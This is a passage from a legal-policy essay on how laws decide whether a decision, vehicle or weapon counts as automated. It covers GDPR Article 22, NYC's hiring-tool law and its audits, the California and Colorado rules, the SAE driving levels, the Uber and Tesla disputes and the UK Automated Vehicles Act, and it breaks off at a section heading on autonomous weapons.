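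Time per case is better evidence of a nominal review than the rate of agreement with the machine. A recruiter who follows the program in 99 cases out of 100 may be approving everything unread, or the program may be good. An auditor could find out which by adding 50 deliberately wrong scores to the queue. If the recruiter corrects only two of them, the review catches very few errors.

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, wrote this idea into its own version in 2025. Under that version, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. Having a person just click to approve a decision no longer keeps it from counting as solely automated, but companies and regulators can now argue about what counts as "meaningful".

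### When a credit score is itself the decision

Splitting a decision between two companies can also keep it from counting as "solely" automated. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will repay and supplies the figure to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only prepared information and that the bank made the decision. The bank could reply that its own employee had decided and that the score was one document in the file. If both were right, Article 22 would apply to neither.

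The Court of Justice of the EU closed this gap on December 7, 2023, when it held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The Court of Justice reasoned that if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, the applicant would have no effective protection, because the bank generally could not explain how SCHUFA had produced it.

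This is a good answer to companies that split up a process to avoid the rules, as a developer might by dividing a coding agent into a planner and a runner. But it makes the credit bureau's legal position depend on how its customers use the score. If one bank refuses everybody below a fixed score and another treats the score as one minor factor among ten, the same score is a decision only when the first bank buys it. The Court set no threshold for "strongly", and a bureau might respond by making its customers promise not to rely too heavily on its scores, without checking whether they keep the promise.

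In a later case, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. Applicants are entitled to this explanation only if the decision counts as automated.

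In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. This would make solely automated decisions easier to justify, but it would not change which decisions count as solely automated.

### New York City and the heaviest criterion

Local Law 144 covers a computational process that issues a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, according to the statutory text quoted in Inside Privacy. The process must come from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, and the employer must use it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An employer that uses such a tool must have it independently audited for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates.

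The city agency that enforces the law has narrowed "substantially assist", a phrase that sounds much broader than "solely". The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) limits the phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgment. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* had objected that the proposed rule appeared to reach only tools that replace human judgment "either entirely or predominantly", although employers do not typically use these tools for final decisions.

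The weight test is easy to manipulate. Suppose an employer gives the program's score 40% of the total, an interview 30% and references 30%. The law applies because the score is the heaviest criterion. If the employer merges the interview and references into one "personal assessment" worth 60%, the law no longer applies, even though every applicant's total stays the same. An employer can also avoid the law by weighting all criteria equally, because the rule requires the score to count for more than any other criterion.

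Stated weights can also be misleading about influence. Let an applicant's total be

T = 0.5S + 0.5I,

where S is the program's score and I is the interviewer's. Suppose the program's scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points, while the interviewer gives nearly everyone about the same mark, with a standard deviation of 2. If the two scores are unrelated, the variance of T is 0.25 × 400 + 0.25 × 4 = 101, and the program contributes 100 of it. On paper the criteria are equal, but the program accounts for about 99% of the differences between applicants. A better test would ask how many applicants would get a different result if the employer ignored the program.

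The rule sets no standard for human review. The reviewer needs no training and does not have to spend a minimum time on each application or look at anything in particular. It is enough that some other criterion carries as much weight as the score and that the employer does not use the score to overrule anyone's conclusion. A recruiter who defers to the program from the start may never form a conclusion that could be overruled, although the employer is then arguably relying on the score alone.

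Employers can also avoid the audit and notice requirements by using the tool before people apply. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that screening counts as an employment decision, so an employer cannot avoid the requirements by leaving the final choice to a manager. But they protect only people who have applied for a specific position. Without an audit, an employer may run a program over a bank of résumés and invite the top 50 people to apply. The requirements do not cover those the program passes over, because they never became candidates.

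### California's two definitions

California's privacy agency finished its regulations on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses must comply with them from January 2027. They cover significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A business "substantially replaces" human decision-making when it uses a technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if that person

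- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyzes the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Falling outside the definition requires meeting every item on this list, so each added requirement widens the law's coverage. The recruiter who confirms a rejection every six seconds fails the requirement to analyze, as would a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim.

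An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by supplying a score that serves as a key factor. The agency dropped those words from the final text. The tool is now out of scope if a recruiter studies each score and résumé carefully, even if the score is the deciding factor every time.

California's regulations and New York's rule each cover some uses of hiring software that the other doesn't. New York's rule covers a score that carries more weight than any other factor, even if a person reviews it carefully, while California's regulations don't. If an untrained recruiter gives the score the same weight as an interview, without understanding what it measures, California's regulations probably cover the tool but New York's rule doesn't. An employer with offices in both places could need an audit in New York and a privacy notice in California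 for the same program.

California's inventory law, by contrast, still covers a system when a human reviews its output. Its definition, reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, covers output that an agency uses to "assist or replace" human discretion and that materially affects people. A tool that helps a human reviewer decide falls under "assist." The system counts as high-risk if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, for instance on access to housing, credit or health care.

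Broad wording achieves little if agencies decide for themselves whether it applies to them. In 2025 the news organization CalMatters reported that nearly 200 California state bodies had answered the first inventory survey and none had declared a high-risk system. Yet the state's prisons use software that scores people's risk of reoffending. New York City also depends on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State's (2026) account of a state audit. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report documented a record number of algorithmic tools.

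### What a missing audit means

Local Law 144 has produced the best evidence of what happens when employers decide whether a definition covers them. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers for the audits and candidate notices the law requires. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

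Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in New York City, and these had posted 14 audits and 12 notices. The sample came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leans toward professional jobs. It also included employers identified in an earlier search, which may have raised the number of audits.

About 95% of the 267 employers published no audit, but this doesn't show that they broke the law, because nobody outside the companies knows how many had to publish one. If the law applied only to the 14 employers that published, compliance was perfect. If it applied to 200, compliance was 7%. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this condition, in which an investigator can confirm compliance but not violations.

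An applicant cannot tell why an employer appears to have published nothing. The employer may lawfully have nothing to publish, because it uses no such tool or gives the score too little weight to meet the rule's test. It might instead be breaking the law by using a covered tool without having heard of the law, or by keeping a completed audit private. The audit may also be online somewhere the students did not find it.

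The researchers also emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits that the students had missed. The other obeyed the law by giving up hiring tools for jobs in New York, though it said it used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found that some employers avoided the tools altogether.

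Employers have a reason to keep bad results private. An audit compares how often the tool selects each group. If it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 30/50, or 0.6. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination, so an employer that publishes one could be sued. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. The published ratios are therefore weak evidence that hiring tools in general are fair.

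The New York State Comptroller's office audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools were misrouted.

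Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published audits. The 17 potential violations concerned matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and how companies posted their results. The comparison is good evidence that the city checked published audits badly, but it doesn't cover employers that published nothing, which raise the harder question of the law's scope.

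The city agency told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. A few months earlier, its commissioner had told the city council that the agency had received few complaints and was not an expert in AI or discrimination (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Few complaints are weak evidence of compliance, because the agency's guidance asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, which an applicant is unlikely to know if the employer has posted no notice.

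According to Timko and Schmidt, the city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violators nobody had complained about. But enforcement may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an interest in algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to make a list of their hiring tools.

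More inspectors would help, but a small change to the law would help more. The city could require every employer that scores applicants by computer to file a short statement that either confirms it has an audit or explains why it thinks it doesn't need one. Failing to file would itself be a violation, and the agency could check the stated reasons. Employers with harmless tools would have to fill in a form, but that is much less of a burden than an audit.

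### Calculators, spam filters and the ranking spreadsheet

Verbs such as "assist" make a definition hard to evade, but they also extend it to ordinary office software. The law that created New York City's earlier task force covered algorithms used "to make or assist in making decisions". O'Shaughnessy recounts the resulting objection that this wording would cover spreadsheet formulas. The objection was correct, since a formula is an algorithm and people use formulas to help them make decisions.

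Drafters usually respond with a list of exclusions, some of them conditional. California's inventory law excludes spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, calculators, databases and any "other compilation of data", however an agency uses them. The state's privacy regulations exclude calculators, databases and spreadsheets only if they do not replace human decision-making. Local Law 144 also lists spreadsheets and junk e-mail filters, but as examples of tools that do not support or replace decisions and do not materially affect people.

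A conditional exclusion removes almost nothing, because a spreadsheet that does not replace anyone's judgment was already outside the definition. Its value is in reassuring small businesses that worry about their payroll files. An unconditional exclusion does narrow the law's coverage, which creates a loophole. If a state agency's spam filter discarded every job application sent from a free e-mail account, it would be screening applicants, but the inventory law would not cover it because spam filters are excluded.

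The spreadsheet that ranks job applicants is a good test of these lists. In this example, its ranking alone determines who gets an interview and, for the inventory law, the employer is a state agency.

| Text | A manager chose the weights | Software fitted the weights to past hires |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered | Covered |
| Local Law 144 | Not covered | Probably covered |
| California privacy regulations | Probably covered | Covered |
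| California state inventory | Doubtful | Probably covered |

Article 22 applies where processing is automated and has a significant effect on a person, so it doesn't need a list of excluded software, and it has none. It covers a spreadsheet that causes someone to lose a job, but not a calculator that adds up a lunch bill.

New York's rule covers only techniques in which a computer "at least in part" identifies the inputs, their relative importance and any other parameters. A spreadsheet whose weights a manager typed in by hand therefore falls outside the law. If regression software sets the weights, the words "at least in part" count against any argument that the computer identified no inputs because a person chose the columns. The European Commission's guidelines on AI systems make a similar distinction between weights that people chose and weights that came from data.

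California's privacy agency gave two examples in a 2024 draft of its regulations. A business that ran a regression on its best managers' data and promoted junior employees who shared their characteristics would be using automated decision-making technology. A manager who used a spreadsheet to total colleagues' ratings of each employee would not, because the spreadsheet merely organized human evaluations. On that reasoning, a hand-weighted spreadsheet would count as such technology if its columns hold facts about applicants, such as years of experience or distance from the office, and nobody reviews the result, but not if they hold people's judgments of the applicants.

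The inventory law does not name spreadsheets. A formula that sorts people does more than compile, even if an agency calls its ranking file a "compilation of data". It is harder to say whether the hand-weighted version comes from "data analytics", one of the sources the definition requires.

Local Law 144's exemption for scoring tools with hand-chosen weights is hard to defend if the law is meant to expose discrimination. A manager who deducts points for a long commute may exclude whole neighborhoods, and with them most applicants of one race, as effectively as a regression would. The best defense of the exemption is that the manager can be asked to justify the weight and ordinary discrimination law already applies to that choice, though this helps only applicants who know the scoring spreadsheet exists.

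### Colorado makes human review a duty

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original act regulated "high-risk" AI systems and was due to start on June 30, 2026. A federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27 while a lawsuit was pending (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed and replaced the 2024 act (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

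Colorado's new act uses one test of influence to define the technology and another to decide when its main duties apply. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), defines the technology as anything that processes personal data and computes an output that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. This definition is as broad as the one in California's inventory law, and it doesn't require the technology to learn from data. The text of the act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), excludes calculators, databases, firewalls, spam filtering and other ordinary technologies. The main duties apply only when the technology is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision in fields such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care.

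Under Colorado's wording, having a human reviewer does not automatically take a tool out of scope. If a recruiter confirms whatever the tool recommends, the tool influences the decision as much as it would with no recruiter. An employer could still argue that a careful recruiter reduces that influence until it is no longer material, so the kind of dispute that New York's rule invites, over how much weight a tool's output carries, could also arise in Colorado.

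Under the act, a person who receives an adverse decision may also correct wrong personal data and ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration." Review is therefore something a covered company owes people, whereas under Article 22 and California's privacy regulations it can greatly reduce what a company owes them. The drawback is that only people who ask will get a review. The company must give notice that it uses the technology and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain in plain language what part the technology played, so applicants should at least know that it was involved.

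These duties begin on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation before suing. An employer that wrongly decides its tool has no material influence therefore risks little at first, so it has a reason to decide doubtful cases in its own favor.

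## Automated vehicles and the human who watches the road

In laws on automated decisions, the test is whether a person really reviews an output before it takes effect. A moving car leaves no time for such a review, so in laws on automated vehicles the test is whether a person has to watch while the car drives. These laws mostly take their terms from SAE International, an engineers' association that writes technical standards for vehicles.

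### Six levels and the line between 2 and 3

SAE International first issued its standard J3016 in January 2014. California's regulations use the April 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. The standard is built around the "dynamic driving task", which means everything a driver does from moment to moment, including steering, braking, watching the road and responding to what appears on it, but not choosing a destination.

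| Level | What the feature does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives and supervises | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly | Lane centering with adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task in limited conditions | Takes over when the feature asks | Traffic-jam driving |
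| 4 | Performs the whole task in limited conditions and needs no one to take over | Rides | Robotaxi confined to one city |
| 5 | Performs the whole task in all conditions | Rides | Robotaxi that can go anywhere |

A level 2 car may steer, accelerate and brake for an hour without help, but the person in the driver's seat is still driving. SAE's chart, printed in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), includes the instruction "You must constantly supervise these support features". At level 3 the person may look away but must drive when the feature requests it. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of the 2014 edition of J3016, calls the boundary between levels 2 and 3 a key distinction.

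*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* defines a car's level by each party's expected role, "based on the design of the driving automation system", and not necessarily by what anyone does. An inspector therefore cannot determine the level just by watching the car drive. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety* describes a method for sorting features into levels and notes that correct sorting requires the manufacturer's description of proper use.

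Suppose two carmakers buy the same highway software. One sells its car as level 2 and tells owners to watch the road at all times. The other sells its car as level 3 and lets owners watch a film until a chime sounds, then gives them ten seconds to take over. Both cars hold the same lane at the same speed, and the level 2 car might even crash less often. The level depends partly on what the system can do, since a level 3 system must detect when the driver needs to take over and give enough warning. But a carmaker whose system can do this may still call it level 2 and tell the driver to keep watching.

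SAE intended the levels as technical descriptions, not legal categories. Legislators used them as legal categories anyway.

### California and Uber's test cars

California began regulating autonomous vehicles with a 2012 statute. Section 38750 of the California Vehicle Code defines autonomous technology by its "capability" to drive a vehicle without a human operator physically controlling or monitoring it. The current wording also ties autonomous vehicles to SAE levels 3, 4 and 5. An earlier version, reproduced by LegiScan, did not mention levels. It excluded vehicles with emergency braking, adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and similar aids if those aids could not drive without human control or monitoring. This exclusion removed almost nothing, like the conditional exclusion for spreadsheets in California's privacy regulations.

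The first serious dispute was over the word "capability." On December 14, 2016, Uber announced rides in San Francisco in converted Volvos, each with an employee behind the wheel, but it had no testing permit. Brian Soublet, chief counsel of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), wrote to Uber the same day. In the letter, which appears in Etopia News' *DMV chief counsel warns Uber about operating self-driving cars* (2016), he explained that permit holders must train their test drivers, show they can pay for damage, and report collisions and any time they had to disengage the technology for safety. Twenty companies already had approval to test 130 vehicles.

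Anthony Levandowski, who led Uber's program, refused to apply for a permit. In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, he argued that the cars needed monitoring "at all times" and were therefore not capable of driving without it. He compared them to cars with Tesla's Autopilot, which thousands of people in the area drove without a permit, and complained that the DMV had not explained the difference.

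The state acted before a court had settled the point. In *'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*, Neri and Tigno (2016) threatened on behalf of the state attorney general to seek an injunction. According to Fortune (2017), the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars a week after the launch, and Uber trucked its fleet to Arizona, where companies needed no special permit.

Uber's reading of the statute would have made the testing permit almost useless. If a car is "capable" only when it can drive safely unwatched, a company needs a testing permit only once its car no longer needs a test driver. Yet the permit rules required trained test drivers, so they must have covered cars that someone was monitoring. The comparison with Autopilot was harder to answer, because the statute mentioned the technology's capability but not its developer's goals. Both cars needed constant supervision,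 and the main difference was that Uber was trying to build a car that would not.

Uber had also relied on its "highly trained vehicle operators". In March 2018, one of its test cars struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the operator had been looking at a phone. A Californian permit might not have prevented the crash, since California's rules also relied on test drivers, but the crash shows that assigning someone to watch the road does not guarantee that they will.

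The California DMV later rewrote its definitions to defeat Uber's argument. Its *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) made the need for a test driver or remote operator to "continuously supervise" the car part of the definition of a test vehicle. The agency replaced that text with regulations approved on April 28, 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Under the new text, in its *Order to Adopt*, the presence of a person who monitors the car "shall not affect" whether it is an autonomous test vehicle. The regulations also cover a vehicle "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at level 3, 4 or 5, which describes Uber's Volvos well.

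The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) applied the words "capable or designed with the goal" to operating without human control or monitoring. The final text applies them only to the SAE levels, and the sentence before them still requires that the vehicle "is capable" of operating without control or monitoring. A company in Uber's position could argue that its vehicle must meet both sentences to fall within the definition, and that an agency cannot widen the statute's word "capability" in any case. A court would probably reject this, because the clause about a monitoring person would then have very little effect.

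### Tesla at level 2

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software changes lanes and obeys traffic signals on city streets, but Tesla classifies it as level 2. Tesla (2025) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride services, that the system does not make a car autonomous, because the driver is responsible for monitoring the road and intervening.

TechYes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter* reports that the DMV held several demonstrations of an early version, consulted experts at the University of California, Berkeley, and agreed that the software was level 2. The agency reserved the right to require permits if the software's capabilities later met the legal definition.

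Because its software counted as level 2, Tesla could let customers use it on public roads without a permit and without sending the DMV the collision and disengagement reports that permit holders had to file. A federal order still requires reports of certain crashes involving level 2 systems, and Tesla had filed three such reports about its California ride service by October 2025.

That service began in July 2025 and had completed more than 40,000 rides by the end of October. Almost all of them used Full Self-Driving at some point, with a Tesla driver in the seat. Waymo, whose robotaxis have no driver, competes with Tesla and so has a commercial interest in how the service is regulated. It wanted the commission to extend its quarterly reports on autonomous taxis to level 2 ride services, according to Electrek (2025). Tesla called the reporting burdensome. Waymo also proposed that passengers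 consent before each ride in a level 2 car and that companies stop marketing such rides as "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Tesla (2026) accepted advance notice but opposed the consent requirement and the marketing restriction, arguing that the driver should decide when to use the system and that state law already prohibits misleading advertising.

The DMV had just used that advertising law against Tesla. It held that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, according to its summary of the decision, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla had advertised a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", but the DMV found that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, either when Tesla advertised them or at the time of the decision. Tesla could avoid a 30-day suspension of its dealer license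 by dropping the name Autopilot or by confirming that its cars could operate without active human monitoring, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). Confirming this would have undermined Tesla's argument that it needed no permit. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced in February that Tesla had dropped the name. Tesla had already started calling the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

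The decision stopped Tesla from advertising autonomy while telling regulators that its cars lacked it. But it also strengthened Tesla's position on permits, because a finding that the cars cannot drive without human monitoring is good evidence that they lack the capability described in the statute.

The 2026 regulations give the DMV more room to disagree in future, because it may classify a car using "any relevant information". California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* lists demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media sources as examples added for clarity. Tesla's old advertisement and the service in Austin, Texas, that it calls autonomous could both be evidence of a design goal. Tesla can reasonably reply that the goal must belong to the feature now in the car, not to the company. Otherwise any carmaker that hoped to build a robotaxi would need a permit for its lane keeping. In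 August 2026 the software was still level 2, although some owners were using it for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026).

The classification also affects how quickly the state can act. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars drove into work zones, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The DMV could impose the ban because Waymo needs its permission to operate. A Tesla owner needs no such permission to use supervised software on the same freeway, so the DMV has none to restrict.

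### The UK's authorization test

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also makes autonomy depend on whether anyone is monitoring. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. That individual can be anywhere, so monitoring by a remote employee with a brake button counts the same as monitoring from the driver's seat.

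The Act then adds a test that is in neither SAE's levels nor California's definition. A vehicle passes if its manufacturer designed or adapted it so that a feature will let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally. California's regulations require only the capability or the design goal, which suits the state's aim of supervising unfinished cars. Requiring both suits the UK test, which decides which cars are good enough for their users to stop watching the road. The UK government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers, and it authorizes vehicles individually or by type.

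Once a vehicle is authorized, a company is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, cannot be prosecuted for most driving offenses committed while the feature is engaged. The Act also makes it an offense to market an unauthorized vehicle in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself. These rules give manufacturers reasons to seek authorization, whereas in California a manufacturer willing to keep a driver in the seat gains little from having its vehicle classed as autonomous.

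Much of the Act depends on further regulations. As of June 2025, the government planned to allow pilot passenger services without a safety driver from spring 2026 and to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Until a vehicle is authorized, its driver remains responsible as usual. The Act would not force Tesla to change its classification either, because a manufacturer that tells drivers to keep watching the road and advertises honestly does not have to apply for authorization.

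### Cruise control, emergency brakes and robotaxis

| System | SAE level | Autonomous vehicle in California? | Traveling autonomously under the UK Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 1 | No | No |
| Automatic emergency braking | 0 | No | No |
| Level 2 car, driver watching | 2 | No | No |
| Level 2 car, driver asleep | 2 | No | Arguably, but it fails the authorization test |
| Robotaxi under test, safety monitor on board | 4 | Yes | No, while the monitor is watching |
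| Robotaxi, remote monitor ready to brake | 4 | Yes | No |
| Robotaxi, remote staff who answer its questions | 4 | Yes | Yes |

Adaptive cruise control is easy to classify because a person still steers. Emergency braking is a better test of a definition. It acts without human control and is most useful when nobody is paying attention, so a definition based only on the absence of human control and monitoring would cover it. SAE's levels 3 to 5 exclude it because they require a system to perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis, and emergency braking only applies the brakes briefly.

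The definitions depend heavily on design, as the case of a sleeping driver shows. Nobody is monitoring the car, so it literally meets the UK's description of autonomous travel. But it cannot pass the authorization test because the manufacturer did not design it to travel that way, so the driver has no immunity. SAE's approach leads to the same result, since the sleeper still has the role of driver. This is sensible for liability because drivers should not escape responsibility by falling asleep.

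California counts a robotaxi as autonomous even when a person is monitoring it. In the UK, the same car is not traveling autonomously while that person is ready to intervene. However, the Act's permits for passenger services also cover trials that aim to develop autonomous vehicles.

Remote staff complicate this distinction. California distinguishes a remote driver, who steers or brakes in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car advice or a new goal. The DMV described a remote driver as "akin to a test driver". San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, quoted that comparison when it questioned whether the rules for such drivers were adequate. Although assistants do not drive, cars can depend heavily on them. During a power outage in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to cross intersections. The staff could not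 keep up with the requests, and cars stopped in traffic. Tesla noted in its filing that its own cars, which had drivers, completed every ride that day.

An operator could also appoint monitors who have too many cars to watch. Suppose one employee watches 20 cars and looks at each for three seconds a minute. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels nearly half a mile between looks. The employee may intend to intervene immediately but cannot do so in practice. Regulators could exclude this arrangement under the UK's wording if they read "immediate" strictly. The question doesn't arise in California, because a monitor makes no difference to the car's status there.

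### Role or record

The strongest reason to define automation by the person's assigned role is that drivers need to know before they set off whether they must watch the road. A driver can follow an instruction to keep watching but cannot calculate a crash rate. Police and insurers can also use the assigned role to identify who may be responsible for a crash, without studying the software.

Measuring how safe automated vehicles are takes a long time. Americans have about 1.2 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles they drive. At that rate, a fleet would average three deaths in 250 million miles and have about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of having none. A manufacturer would therefore need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with reasonable confidence that its cars were safer, and a major software update could make the earlier miles poor evidence. Simpler measures can mislead. California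 dropped its disengagement reports in 2026 because they counted precautionary takeovers and gave little insight into safety. Companies must now report takeovers made in response to a system failure.

Another weakness of crash figures from supervised cars is that they measure the software and an attentive human together, so they cannot show what would happen if the human stopped watching. Tesla, for example, reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles with its driver assistance in use, against a US average of one for every 702,000 miles. A smaller problem is that drivers use such systems disproportionately on highways, where crashes are rarer, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

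Relying on the driver's role becomes a bigger problem as the software improves. A driver who has to correct the car every five miles has good reason to stay alert, but if the car needs correcting only once in 10,000 miles, many owners will go most of a year without intervening, and few people can watch attentively for that long. The driver's legal role stays the same even as the driver becomes less able to perform it, and SAE's levels do not reflect this at all. California can consider more than the manual when it classifies a car, and the UK requires evidence of safety before it lets anyone stop watching the road, but both still let a manufacturer stay at level 2 by leaving the responsibility with the driver.

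Regulators could require more information about these cars without classifying them all as autonomous. Waymo's proposal for quarterly reports from level 2 ride services would cover cars driven by professionals, whose employers already keep records of their trips. Tesla objects to treating those cars differently from privately owned ones with the same software, but it is reasonable to expect a company that carries paying passengers to give the public more information than a private owner does.

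## Autonomous weapons and the selection of targets

The test in laws on automated vehicles is whether a person has to watch the road, whereas definitions of autonomous weapons depend on who picks the target. Under most of these definitions, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. "Engage" means attack and is rarely disputed, but governments have argued about the meaning of "select" for more than a decade.

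They have done so mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and some other arms. A group of government experts works on autonomous weapons under the treaty and decides by consensus.

### Three versions of the formula

The US definition is in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The revision dropped the word "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023), but this makes no difference because the directive defines an operator as a person. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari,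 2026) still cites the 2023 text.

The directive's definition includes weapons whose operators can override them, so a gun still counts as autonomous when a sailor watches it with a hand on the stop button. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, by contrast, a vehicle does not count as travelling autonomously if a person is monitoring it and ready to intervene.

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons in almost the same words, as weapons that "select and engage" targets "without human intervention". The UN expert group has changed its wording repeatedly, as Sari's history of the drafts shows.

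| Date | Wording | What the weapon must do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | "identification, selection or engagement" | Any one of the three |
| August 2024 | "identify, select and engage", or support these tasks | All three, or help with them |
| November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | Engage, and at least one of the others |
| May 2025 | "select and engage" | Both |
| December 2025 and June 2026 | "identify, select, and engage" | All three |

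The "and/or" text covers weapons that engage targets by themselves and also identify them, select them or both by themselves. The text of June 2026 covers only weapons that do all three by themselves. The difference between the texts depends on how identifying relates to selecting. In 2025 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, took the view that selecting a target includes identifying it. If so, the "and/or" text covers every weapon that identifies and engages targets by itself, including a missile that recognizes and attacks a tank its crew chose, while the June 2026 text covers only weapons that also choose the target.

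That explains why some delegations insisted on "and". They feared that a broad definition would lead to restrictions on weapons that armies already use lawfully. Others wanted "and/or" to close loopholes. Supporters of "and" cited the group's 2019 conclusion as a precedent, although, as Sari points out, that conclusion uses "or".

If selecting includes identifying, the word "identify" adds nothing to the current text. The chair restored it because some states consider identification a separate phase of targeting. He also added a sub-paragraph to address concerns that the word would narrow the definition, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Those concerns were reasonable. Sari finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the group's debates, from detecting an object to legally classifying it as a military objective. Almost any guided weapon can detect an object,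 but it is doubtful that any can make the legal judgment. A government wanting to keep a weapon outside the definition could adopt the legal meaning and argue that the weapon only matches shapes.

### The officer who approves every target

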